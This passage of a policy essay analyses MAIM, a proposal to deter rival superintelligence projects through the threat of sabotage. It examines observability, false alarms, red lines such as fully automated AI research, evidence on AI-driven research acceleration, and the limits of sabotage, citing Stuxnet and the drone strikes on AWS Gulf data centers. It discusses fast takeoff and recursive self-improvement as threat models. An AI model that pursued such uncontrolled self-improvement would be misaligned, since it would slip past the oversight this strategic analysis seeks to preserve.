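Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that these gaps undermine MAIM. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold considers the framework a useful starting point, but thinks it depends on more reliable observation than either the United States or China can manage.

Arnold's first objection is that the things governments can count are poor proxies for progress. The MAIM proposal emphasizes compute, chips and data centers. Arnold argues that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data could matter as much, and a foreign government can hardly count those. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It rivaled leading American models, and DeepSeek had apparently built it with far less money and hardware.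 Arnold quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base model for R1, put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments. In September 2025 the company reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000. The company's total spending on research and chips was certainly much higher, and outsiders are still unsure what hardware it has. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* had to rely on a leaked transcript to examine what DeepSeek could realistically do with its reported compute.

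The low figure for the final run still supports Arnold's argument. At 1.6 kilowatts each, 2,048 chips need a little over three megawatts, which is less than a hundredth of what New Carlisle uses and far too little to stand out in a satellite image. But DeepSeek was catching up with models that American companies had already built, which usually takes fewer resources than building them first. The episode shows that a government can misjudge how close a rival is, but it is weaker evidence that a rival could reach superintelligence first with a small cluster, especially since the leading companies have kept building larger ones.

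The second problem is speed, because MAIM assumes that rivals have time to notice an advance and respond. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in minutes, hours or days. Spying and verification could not keep up with that. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If they are right, a government with good sources would have time to act. The extra months would not help much with satellites alone, because a recursion could start in existing buildings with no change visible from above.

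Arnold also expects superintelligence research to be spread over many companies and sites. When he wrote, at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models, several of them at more than one site, and there were more laboratories in allied European countries. Companies have since done more to link distant data centers. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Project Rainier spans three states. In China, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a network opened in December 2025 connects 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. Introl is a vendor repeating the project's own claim, so the figure should be treated with caution until somebody reports training a large model that way.

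Splitting a project among three or four giant campuses doesn't conceal it, because each campus is still conspicuous, although a foreign government would have to work out that they were cooperating. A project spread over many small sites would be harder to detect. One that needed 1,000 megawatts could use twenty sites of 50 megawatts, each about as small as anything in Epoch AI's database. The Federation of American Scientists points out that data centers of modest size may occupy existing buildings or stand in cities, where they lack the usual outward signs. China had 633 hyperscale and large data centers in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), so most people would have no reason to notice another.

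A developer can also choose cooling equipment that is harder to see. Many water-cooled chillers are installed indoors. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, and Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest sites emit too much heat to go underground easily. Using twenty small sites instead would require twenty sets of staff, chip deliveries and power contracts, which would give spies more chances to hear about them. It is hard to tell from public research how well deliberate concealment works, because researchers can count only the data centers they find.

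*Superintelligence Strategy* briefly addresses dispersal, suggesting that AI-assisted verification could help in the far future if AI development becomes less centralized or needs less compute. Arnold objects that such verification tools don't exist and might arrive only after the dangerous stage has passed. His objection has become more pressing since then because linked campuses have spread, though the largest known sites are still growing quickly.

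The last problem Arnold raises is that espionage may provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. An agent who can find out how close a company is to superintelligence can probably steal the research as well, and the company's government will not know which the agent came for. During the Cold War, the superpowers tolerated some spying on each other, but botched missions still caused dangerous crises. Under MAIM, each side would also have reason to deceive the other about its progress, because a project that looks unimpressive is less likely to attract sabotage.

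Arnold thinks China can monitor its rival more easily for now, because American laboratories are poorly protected and a closed, authoritarian state can watch foreigners and its own researchers much more closely. The United States has one advantage, which is that leading Chinese companies often publish their models, so an American government might know what those models can do while knowing little about the ones China has kept secret. If only one side can see well, the other has to guess when deciding whether to act.

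### How many alarms would be false?

Observers can miss a dangerous project or raise an alarm over a harmless one. Arnold's example of a false alarm is an American government that sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead in AI, when China is actually preparing a national cloud service. The example is realistic, because China has had a national program to expand its computing capacity, known as East Data, West Computing, since 2022.

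False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the detection method is quite good. Suppose a country has 600 large data centers, close to China's total in 2023, and 5% of them, or 30, host a dangerous project. An intelligence service has a test that catches 80% of the dangerous sites and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It will flag 24 of the dangerous sites and miss 6, but it will also flag 57 of the 570 harmless ones. About 70% of its 81 alarms will be false.

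False alarms outnumber correct ones because most sites are harmless. Ten percent of the 570 harmless sites is 57, while 80% of the 30 dangerous ones is 24. Nobody knows the true figures, and the assumption that 5% of sites are dangerous may well be too high, since even a determined government would probably run only a few projects of this kind. The table shows what happens if 1% of sites are dangerous, and what happens if the service raises an alarm only when a second test with the same error rates also flags the site.

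| Assumption | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Dangerous sites missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of sites dangerous, one test | 24 | 57 | 70% | 6 |
| 1% of sites dangerous, one test | about 5 | about 59 | 93% | about 1 |
| 5% of sites dangerous, two tests | about 19 | about 6 | 23% | about 11 |

The second test removes most of the false alarms but misses nearly twice as many dangerous sites. The improvement also depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. Satellite images and power records tend to make the same mistakes, because both would flag any large, busy site. A report from a company insider is a better second test, since the insider can be right about the workload even if the outward signs are misleading.

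An intelligence service would concentrate on the few sites with the most advanced chips and the best researchers. The share of dangerous projects among those sites might be much higher than 5%, which is a fair reason to expect fewer false alarms than in the example. This reasoning holds only as long as dangerous projects need the most conspicuous sites.

Under MAIM, a single alarm should therefore seldom justify an attack. If 70% of alarms are false, a government that responded to each with sabotage would mostly damage cloud services and research centers. It would do better to investigate the alarm or ask the other side for an explanation, though it might not have the patience, given the pressure to strike early.

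### Is poor visibility a problem only for MAIM?

In a reply that names Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they deny that this counts against MAIM in particular. They argue that any race to superintelligence would involve frightened governments with incomplete information, which might attack too early or attack the wrong thing. They add that MAIM at least includes proposals for reducing the danger, such as inspections and a clear escalation ladder.

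MAIM did not create the uncertainty about rivals' data centers, and abandoning it would not help states observe them better. A critic who thinks poor observation makes sabotage too dangerous still has to explain what would restrain a government that suspects its rival is nearing a monopoly and has no agreed way to check.

The reply is less convincing as a defense of deterrence itself. If a project could plausibly run unnoticed on chips that are already installed, its leaders might reasonably take the chance, and they would not be more cautious just because other strategies share the problem. MAIM also requires stronger evidence than some alternatives do, because a government that wrecked a data center based on a mistaken estimate might start the conflict it was trying to avoid, while one that responded to uncertainty by improving its own defenses could survive the same mistake with some loss.

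The threat could also make observation harder. Companies now announce their giant campuses to impress investors and customers. If they believed a foreign government was using those announcements to choose targets, they would have reason to publish less and to spread their chips over more sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state which hides and fortifies its projects signals hostile intentions, and that its rivals can raise the pressure in response. That may discourage open fortification, but a state that successfully hides a project sends its rivals no such signal.

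## What would count as crossing the line?

A government with a good source inside a rival's data center would still have to decide which activity there justified sabotage. The main example in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish from the research that people now do with AI's help. MIRI quotes a post on X in which Hendrycks described the red line more concretely, as "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research".

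An appendix to the strategy lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as capabilities that deserve particular attention. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer these to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most tasks. AI systems' abilities are uneven, and a system might automate much of the economy before it could fold clothes, so people would never agree on when AGI arrived.

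The appendix does not claim that each of these capabilities would justify an attack. Virology is mainly a matter for nonproliferation, while hacking could call for either nonproliferation or deterrence, depending on who has the ability and how much damage it could do.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's April 2025 essay on MAIM, drew up a checklist for successful deterrence:

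1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the line clearly.
4. The deterring state is believably capable of carrying out its threat.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the other state could gain.
7. The other state responds sufficiently to costs and benefits.

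Conditions 4 to 7 depend on what sabotage can achieve and on how governments weigh the risks. Conditions 1 to 3 concern the line itself, and Abecassis considers MAIM's failure to meet them its major flaw. An invasion of Taiwan would meet all three, because China can't invade without launching an attack, satellites would detect the fleet, and both governments understand what counts as an invasion.

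Lines for AI meet the same three conditions much less well. The table applies the conditions to an intelligence recursion, a specific capability, and a limit on the size of a chip cluster.

| Candidate line | Must a state cross it to gain dominance? | Can a rival monitor it? | Can governments state it clearly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully automated AI research | Probably, if a recursion is the only fast route. A project that kept a few people involved might go nearly as fast without crossing it | Poorly from outside. It takes a source in the company or an inspection | Easily, but they could argue about what "fully" means |
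| A named capability, such as expert-level hacking | Not necessarily, since a different capability might be decisive | Only by testing the model, and testing it again as it improves | Yes, if they agree on a test and a score |
| A chip cluster above a set size | Only while leading models need clusters that large | Fairly well, from satellite images and power supplies | Yes, as a number of chips or megawatts |

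Cluster size is the easiest limit to check, but it is the weakest sign of whether a project is dangerous. Automated research is much closer to what governments fear, but it is also much harder to observe.

### How much time would be left?

Abecassis argues that a state that waits until a rival has put automated researchers to work is reacting as late as it possibly could. Autonomous programming is an acceptable use of AI, but the same system, given a different task, might soon produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Analysts of nuclear proliferation call the time between deciding to build a bomb and having the material for one "breakout time", and the equivalent for AI could be very short.

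Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of a tenfold speedup in research. Suppose a foreign government needs two months to detect a recursion and another month to agree on a response. By then, the project would have made progress that would previously have taken 30 months. If superintelligence was ten years of ordinary research away when the recursion began, the government would still have nine months to act, but if it was only two years away, the response would come too late.

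Nobody has observed a recursion, so there is no precedent for how long one would take. Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years, while Abecassis allows that it might go much faster.

The number of chips might not limit the speed much either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, warns that once AI systems can automate research, breakout times may be very short even with limited compute. Governments might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Checking that a rival had done so would be difficult, because the rival could start again from a single hidden copy of the weights.

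### Progress in small steps

A state can also approach a red line so gradually that no single step seems to justify a response. Strategists call this salami slicing, and Abecassis points to the same problem in Ukraine and Taiwan. In AI, this could happen without anyone intending it, because he expects the help researchers get from their models to increase smoothly.

Figures from 2026 fit this expectation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated Claude as leading under 1% of its AI research in February and 26% by August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share rose by an average of about four percentage points a month. A government that had accepted one month's figure would have struggled to explain why the next month's was intolerable. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude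 led.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It based this judgment on its own measurements and said that people still set the company's research priorities. It hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining.

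The most detailed outside check came in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Human researchers were still in control, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the older name for AI that improves itself.)

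METR reached its own conclusions, but from data that Anthropic supplied. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on why progress sped up, and a foreign government could get the evidence only by stealing it.

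Whether a developer has crossed a red line can depend on the measure used. Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Anthropic would already have crossed a red line at "tenfold acceleration" if it were measured by staff estimates of their productivity, but would be far short of it if it were measured by how fast the models improve.

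### A company that could not place its own line

Anthropic had set itself a numerical threshold much lower than a recursion. It would cross the threshold when AI doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years of progress took roughly one. Even with access to all its own data, Anthropic had trouble deciding whether it had crossed the threshold.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the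 catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Four days later, in its safety document for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told American securities regulators that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

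A full recursion should be easier to recognize than a doubling, because people would no longer be doing the research. But the months before it would probably look much like these, when experts who had seen the internal data disagreed about whether the company had crossed the line. Analysts in Beijing would have had to make the same judgment with far less information, and a mistake could have led them to attack.

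Drawing the line at a procedure could reduce the ambiguity. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news coverage, describes a rule at Anthropic under which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on future models for 14 days. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Whether a company waited has a yes-or-no answer, which helps with the third condition. The rule does little for the second, because a foreign government would need the company's internal records to find out. It also exempts safety research, and rivals could argue about what counts as safety research.

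### Capabilities that arrive together and keep growing

A government could set its line earlier, at the development of AI that would be capable of a recursion. Abecassis sees several difficulties with this. One is that AI capabilities tend to advance together, so a company building a better programming assistant would probably also build a better AI researcher. A line that covered AI researchers would therefore also cover programming assistants, which are among the commercial uses that MAIM is supposed to leave alone.

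Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, such as how good it will be at finding weaknesses in software. A government that attacks during training is therefore acting on a forecast that even the developer couldn't make with confidence. But if it waits for the finished model, it will learn of the capability only once its rival has it.

Testing a model at the end of its main training run is not enough, because its abilities can grow considerably afterward. Developers give a model further, cheaper training for particular tasks, and they write software, known as scaffolding, that lets it use tools and work through long assignments. A model that fell below the agreed line in March might cross it in June without a large new training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the same concern about warning time. Rivals might find a large training run fairly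 easy to sabotage but could have great difficulty detecting or preventing a small amount of extra training on an existing model.

Capability tests can still be useful despite these difficulties. Hendrycks and colleagues are right that skill at hacking or virology is easier to measure than AGI, and governments could agree to repeat the tests whenever a developer changed a model. That would require continuing access to the model, which a rival has little reason to grant without a wider agreement.

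### Does the line have to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that it does. They maintain that a recursion is already a usable line. More importantly, they see a precise line as only one way to shape a rival's view of the risks. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws also routinely require people to behave "reasonably" and still influence what they do.

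Ambiguity can even help against salami slicing, because a government that has to guess where the line is may stop earlier than one that knows exactly how far it can go. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that ambiguity has limits, and they agree that a threat to attack when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to work. They expect regular talks to clarify how each side would respond to particular developments.

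The examples support only part of the argument. The United States would know at once if its power grid went down, even if its response was uncertain. A rival might not know that an AI project had crossed the line, because the act itself would be hidden. The grid's survival is also weak evidence that the nuclear threat worked, because a country capable of such an attack may have had other reasons not to try it. And while courts settle disputes about what is reasonable, Washington and Beijing would have no court to decide whether a research program was "fully" automated.

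Hendrycks and Khoja expect transparency to make more precise lines possible. Abecassis considers it circular to rely on threats of sabotage to obtain that transparency, because a state would be threatening to attack over a line it couldn't monitor until its threat had secured inspections. He thinks the state might have to threaten other assets instead, such as ordinary data centers or industries unrelated to AI, which would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this, since they expect deterrence to begin with espionage and add inspections later. Suspicion based on espionage may be enough to start negotiations, but it's a poor basis for deciding exactly when to attack.

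### An earlier line

Abecassis proposes moving the line to something states can see more easily, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. This would also change the purpose of deterrence. MAIM tries to restrain the most dangerous projects while AI development continues, whereas a line this early would prevent advanced AI from being developed at all.

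This line would do much better on monitoring and communication. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a very large campus is visible long before it opens. A rival would have months or years to object, instead of weeks. The line would also apply to every large project, so governments would not have to work out which one was dangerous.

Choosing the number would still be hard. A limit of 1,000 megawatts would force Amazon to shut down part of its New Carlisle campus. A limit of 2,000 megawatts would not affect existing sites, but if the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, a developer would reach that limit in less than a year. The limit might also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Stopping chip production would not remove the chips already installed, which may be enough for some dangerous work.

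Abecassis acknowledges that this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. The chips that might run a recursion could also speed up drug research or serve paying customers. MIRI regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course, so its researchers think the delay is well worth accepting. A government that thinks superintelligence is distant would see the delay as a large and certain loss, and might not believe that a rival would go to war over a data center under construction. Abecassis himself asks why, apart from export controls, governments are not already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress.

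The two sides are closer on this than their essays suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a recursion may be too close to superintelligence to be a workable line, and they think inspections could then help states commit to earlier lines with more margin for error. Abecassis would start with what governments can already observe, while Hendrycks and Khoja would start with the activity they fear most and adopt earlier lines as inspections improved. The second approach preserves more of AI's benefits but depends on governments agreeing to those inspections before a recursion begins.

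## Could sabotage stop a large AI project?

Wherever governments draw the line, the strength of a threat to sabotage a project that crosses it depends on how much damage they could do. Sabotage might only delay the project, so that the same people finish the same system later. Most of the public evidence concerns this outcome. Sabotage might also destroy the project, leaving the developer with neither the chips nor the trained model. Keeping the country from trying again is much harder, because it would still have its engineers, its other data centers and whatever chips it could make or buy.

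### Counting the lost days

Suppose a developer plans a 120-day training run on one campus. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals so that a fault does not erase all their progress. If somebody corrupts the run and the engineers notice after ten days, they can return to the last good copy and repeat those ten days, finishing the model on day 130. Abecassis expects engineers to catch such interference early because they monitor a model's performance closely throughout training. If they didn't notice until the end, they could lose all 120 days.

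Now suppose that the developer loses half its chips on day 60. Sixty days of work remain, but the surviving chips need 120 days to do it, so the run ends on day 180 instead of day 120. More generally:

Added delay = days of work remaining × (share of chips lost ÷ share of chips surviving)

| Share of chips lost on day 60 | Added delay |
| --- | --- |
| 11% | about 7 days |
| 50% | 60 days |
| 75% | 180 days |
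| 100% | time to rebuild the site or move the work |

The formula assumes that the surviving chips work as well as before and that the developer neither replaces the lost ones nor stops to investigate. Replacements would shorten the delay. Damage to the power supply or the network would lengthen it by idling undamaged chips.

The delay from an attack depends as much on its timing as on the number of chips lost. In a 120-day training run, losing half the chips on day 12 adds 108 days, while losing half on day 108 adds only 12. An attack therefore causes the longest delay early in the run, when a foreign government knows least about what the model will be able to do.

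If the developer loses the whole site, it has to rebuild. Amazon took about 16 months to get from cleared land to the first seven working buildings at New Carlisle. At that pace, the run would end 16 months late if a copy of the weights survived elsewhere, and 18 months late if the developer had to start over. A real rebuild might be faster, since the site would already have its permits and grid connection, or slower if replacement chips were scarce. The developer might not wait for the rebuild. If it had a second campus half the size of the first, it could move the saved weights there and finish 60 days late, displacing whatever work the second campus had been doing.

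Whether these delays matter depends on how far behind the rival is. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart. If the gap is six months, a one-week delay hardly matters, a sixty-day delay uses up a third of the lead, and a sixteen-month rebuild would put the leader well behind. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney counts attacks as successful if they set American AI back by at least six months. In the example, an attacker would have to remove three-quarters of the chips at the midpoint to cause that much delay.

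The sixteen-month delay applies to only one company. Several American companies train frontier models, so if the leader lost its only site while its closest American competitor was two months behind, the country's best model would arrive about two months late. China would have to disable several companies' projects to cause a longer delay. An attack would do far more damage if a government had gathered most of the talent and chips into a single national project in one place.

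Each day of sabotage would delay more research during a recursion, when AI systems are automating AI research. If automated researchers were doing ten days' worth of ordinary research every day, stopping them for sixty days would delay 20 months' worth of ordinary progress. The rival would still gain only sixty days to catch up, negotiate or prepare, and the automated researchers would then resume at the same speed.

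Sabotage could also leave a developer with a finished model that it was afraid to use. Delaney points out that if China tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might not trust the model for sensitive military work. The American lead would then be worth less even if training had finished on time. This effect is hard to measure and would fade as developers got better at checking their models, but unlike most effects of sabotage, it would persist after the developer restored a backup.

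### Stuxnet and the limits of covert damage

The best-known case of one state sabotaging another's strategic technology is Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers uncovered in 2010. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. According to Abecassis's essay for MIRI, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected.

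Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's nuclear program, but it did not destroy it or persuade Iran to give it up. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. By 2015, when Iran agreed with six world powers to limit enrichment, it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as when Stuxnet struck. American aircraft bombed Natanz in June 2025.

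Abecassis thinks that an attack of this kind on AI hardware would do no better. A country's AI chips have different designs and belong to different organizations, so a weapon made for one group of machines might not work on another. Once operators saw machines failing, they could protect the rest by switching off the power. He concludes that the attack would probably cause only a slowdown. In the training example, a developer that lost 11% of its chips at the midpoint would finish about a week late, which supports his conclusion, at least for hardware.

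Still, 11% is a weak basis for predictions. It comes from one attack on one plant, and it may understate the damage the worm's makers could have done, since they seem to have wanted slow, puzzling failures that would keep the worm hidden. It also leaves out the time Iranian engineers spent working out why their machines kept breaking. If the higher estimates of the delay are right, breaking about a tenth of the machines delayed Iran by far more than a tenth of a year. Abecassis's point about varied hardware applies better to a whole country than to a single campus, where one company may have installed hundreds of thousands of chips of the same design.

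Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies working through an imagined crisis. In two of them, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he adds that this is "obviously a limited sample".

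The number of games is only part of the problem. In an exercise of this kind, somebody has to decide how much damage each attack does without real cases to base the decision on. The results are therefore better evidence of what players do with the power to sabotage than of how well sabotage works. The players readily used sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues predict governments would, but their opponents carried on regardless, which is the opposite of what deterrence requires.

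Researchers at the same institute have been less pessimistic about sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which appeared a month after Abecassis's essay, rates the potential for sabotage as "likely high" while frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, though it says this could change. Its open questions include how effective the various kinds of sabotage would be and how long a country would take to make its own chips, build a data center or regain a given level of AI capability. Those rebuilding times largely determine whether an attack delays a project by weeks or years, and outsiders know little about them.

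### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centers

The first evidence of what a wartime attack by a state does to large commercial data centers came on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The day before, the United States and Israel had bombed cities across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The drone attack was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud providers, according to the Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

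Drones directly hit two of the sites, both in the United Arab Emirates. AWS said that a strike close to the third, in Bahrain, had damaged its equipment. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* instead attributes that damage to debris from a downed drone. The attacks damaged buildings and interrupted the power supply, and the water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment.

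According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), AWS divides each of its regions into at least three groups of data centers called "availability zones". The zones are a meaningful distance apart but within 100 km of one another, and if one fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. The third kept running, though some of its services suffered too. Bahrain also lost one of its zones.

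The loss quickly affected companies that rented servers, storage and databases from AWS. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms and several large banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, reported disruptions. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment to Tom's Hardware. An Air Force contractor said the military's classified work was in facilities on American soil, but that the strikes might have affected contractors' data.

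Engineers began repairs and software fixes at the same time. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports that they prioritized storage and databases because many other services depended on them, and that AWS told customers to back up their data immediately and consider moving elsewhere. Within days the company reported progress in the Emirates. AP noted that the disruption seemed localized and limited, unlike earlier software faults at AWS that had caused outages around the world.

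The longer-term damage was worse than those first reports suggested. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS announced it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. The damage in Bahrain had exceeded what the region's backup arrangements could withstand. AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and expected to say more about Bahrain in early 2027. It said that most customers in both regions had already moved, using backups where they had them.

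Iran also threatened AI infrastructure specifically. About a month after the first strikes, it named Microsoft, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other American companies as possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened a $30 billion data center in the Emirates that is part of Stargate, OpenAI's building program. Help Net Security concluded that costly buildings full of sensitive hardware are within range of cheap drones and ballistic missiles. But Iran never attacked the site, so the episode doesn't show how well the data center would have withstood an attack. It is not publicly known why Iran held back.

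### From cloud outages to frontier training

The attacks show that Hendrycks and colleagues are right on one point. A fairly small physical attack can put a modern data center out of use for more than six months, longer than the entire 120-day training run. Backup arrangements designed for one failure at a time may not survive several attacks at once.

They are much weaker evidence that anyone could stop frontier training. The struck sites were commercial cloud facilities, and none of the accounts reports that a frontier model was in training there or how many AI chips AWS lost. Commercial outages may exaggerate the harm from briefly interrupting a training run. A bank that cannot reach its records has an emergency within minutes, but a training run can stop for a week and continue from its last saved copy. Such outages may also understate the harm from losing a whole site, because a developer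 that loses 100,000 tightly linked chips needs another group of that size, while a cloud company can serve a customer in Dubai from almost anywhere.

Permanent data loss is easy to prevent. Customers lost only the data they had stored in a single region. A developer that kept a copy of its model's weights on another continent would still have the finished model if its campus burned down, and a rival that destroyed the campus would have to assume that the model still existed somewhere. But each copy gives thieves another target, which conflicts with the goal of nonproliferation.

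The Gulf sites were also unusual because they were close to Iran. New Carlisle, in Indiana, is far from China, and Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is far from the United States. Either country would regard an attack on its site as an act of war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a research center at the American policy institute RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney likewise mentions a setback of years only when he discusses nuclear weapons.

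In writing about MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues usually ask whether a state could interrupt a particular training run, which would mean disabling one campus or a few linked ones. Mazarr's figure of hundreds of targets applies to stopping a country from training any frontier model, which would mean dealing with every site that could take over the work. Delaney is right that compute is "currently very centralized", so Hendrycks and colleagues have a plausible case that sabotage could delay a known project by months. Nobody has a comparable case for keeping the United States or China from starting another. Even with its Bahrain region beyond recovery, AWS promised long-term support to its customers there and was already replacing equipment in the Emirates.

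Public models can't settle how much delay to expect either. In Clancy and Naugle's model of national AI power, each country can attack the other's compute, electricity, water, data and workforce. But according to Help Net Security, the model maps these relationships without simulating them numerically, so it can't be used to estimate whether a given attack would delay a project by a month or a year.

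### The case for leaving data centers exposed

Sabotage's limited power to delay a project would shrink further if developers buried or fortified their sites. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to bury or fortify them, and they expect that burying a site would add years to its construction anyway.

A developer in a close race could hardly accept that delay, because data centers are growing so quickly. The power capacity of the largest site has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, the largest site above ground would grow about fivefold if burial added two years to construction, and about twelvefold if it added three.

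Money is a smaller obstacle to burying data centers. Chips and servers usually account for well over half the cost of an AI data center. If the buildings and power equipment made up a third of a $30 billion site, and burial doubled the cost of that third, the bill would rise by $10 billion. That is a lot for a company, but a government could bear it if it believed the winner of the AI race would dominate the world.

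Burying a data center would also leave part of it exposed. Even if the chips were under a mountain, the cooling equipment would need access to the open air, and the site's electricity would probably come from outside.

Although burying a data center is a poor way to win next year's race, it might be a sensible way to prepare for a later one. A government could start digging now, train its current models above ground, and have the shelter ready for a project it expects in the 2030s. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that construction would warn rivals, who might attack before the shelter was ready.

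Iran's Fordow plant offers a partial test of that answer. Iran built it inside a mountain, and Western leaders revealed its existence in 2009, before it had begun to enrich uranium. The discovery caused great alarm and helped bring tougher sanctions, but nobody bombed the plant until June 2025. So the discovery of a fortified site raises suspicion, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, without necessarily provoking a quick attack. The United States eventually attacked Fordow with some of the heaviest conventional bombs in existence. Because the plant was buried, few other countries could have attempted this.

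### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a model

Hendrycks and colleagues present an agreement against fortification as the equivalent of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty originally allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defense sites each, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site, so neither side could defend its whole territory. The treaty shows that bitter rivals can agree to stay vulnerable when each sees that defenses would only lead to a more dangerous competition.

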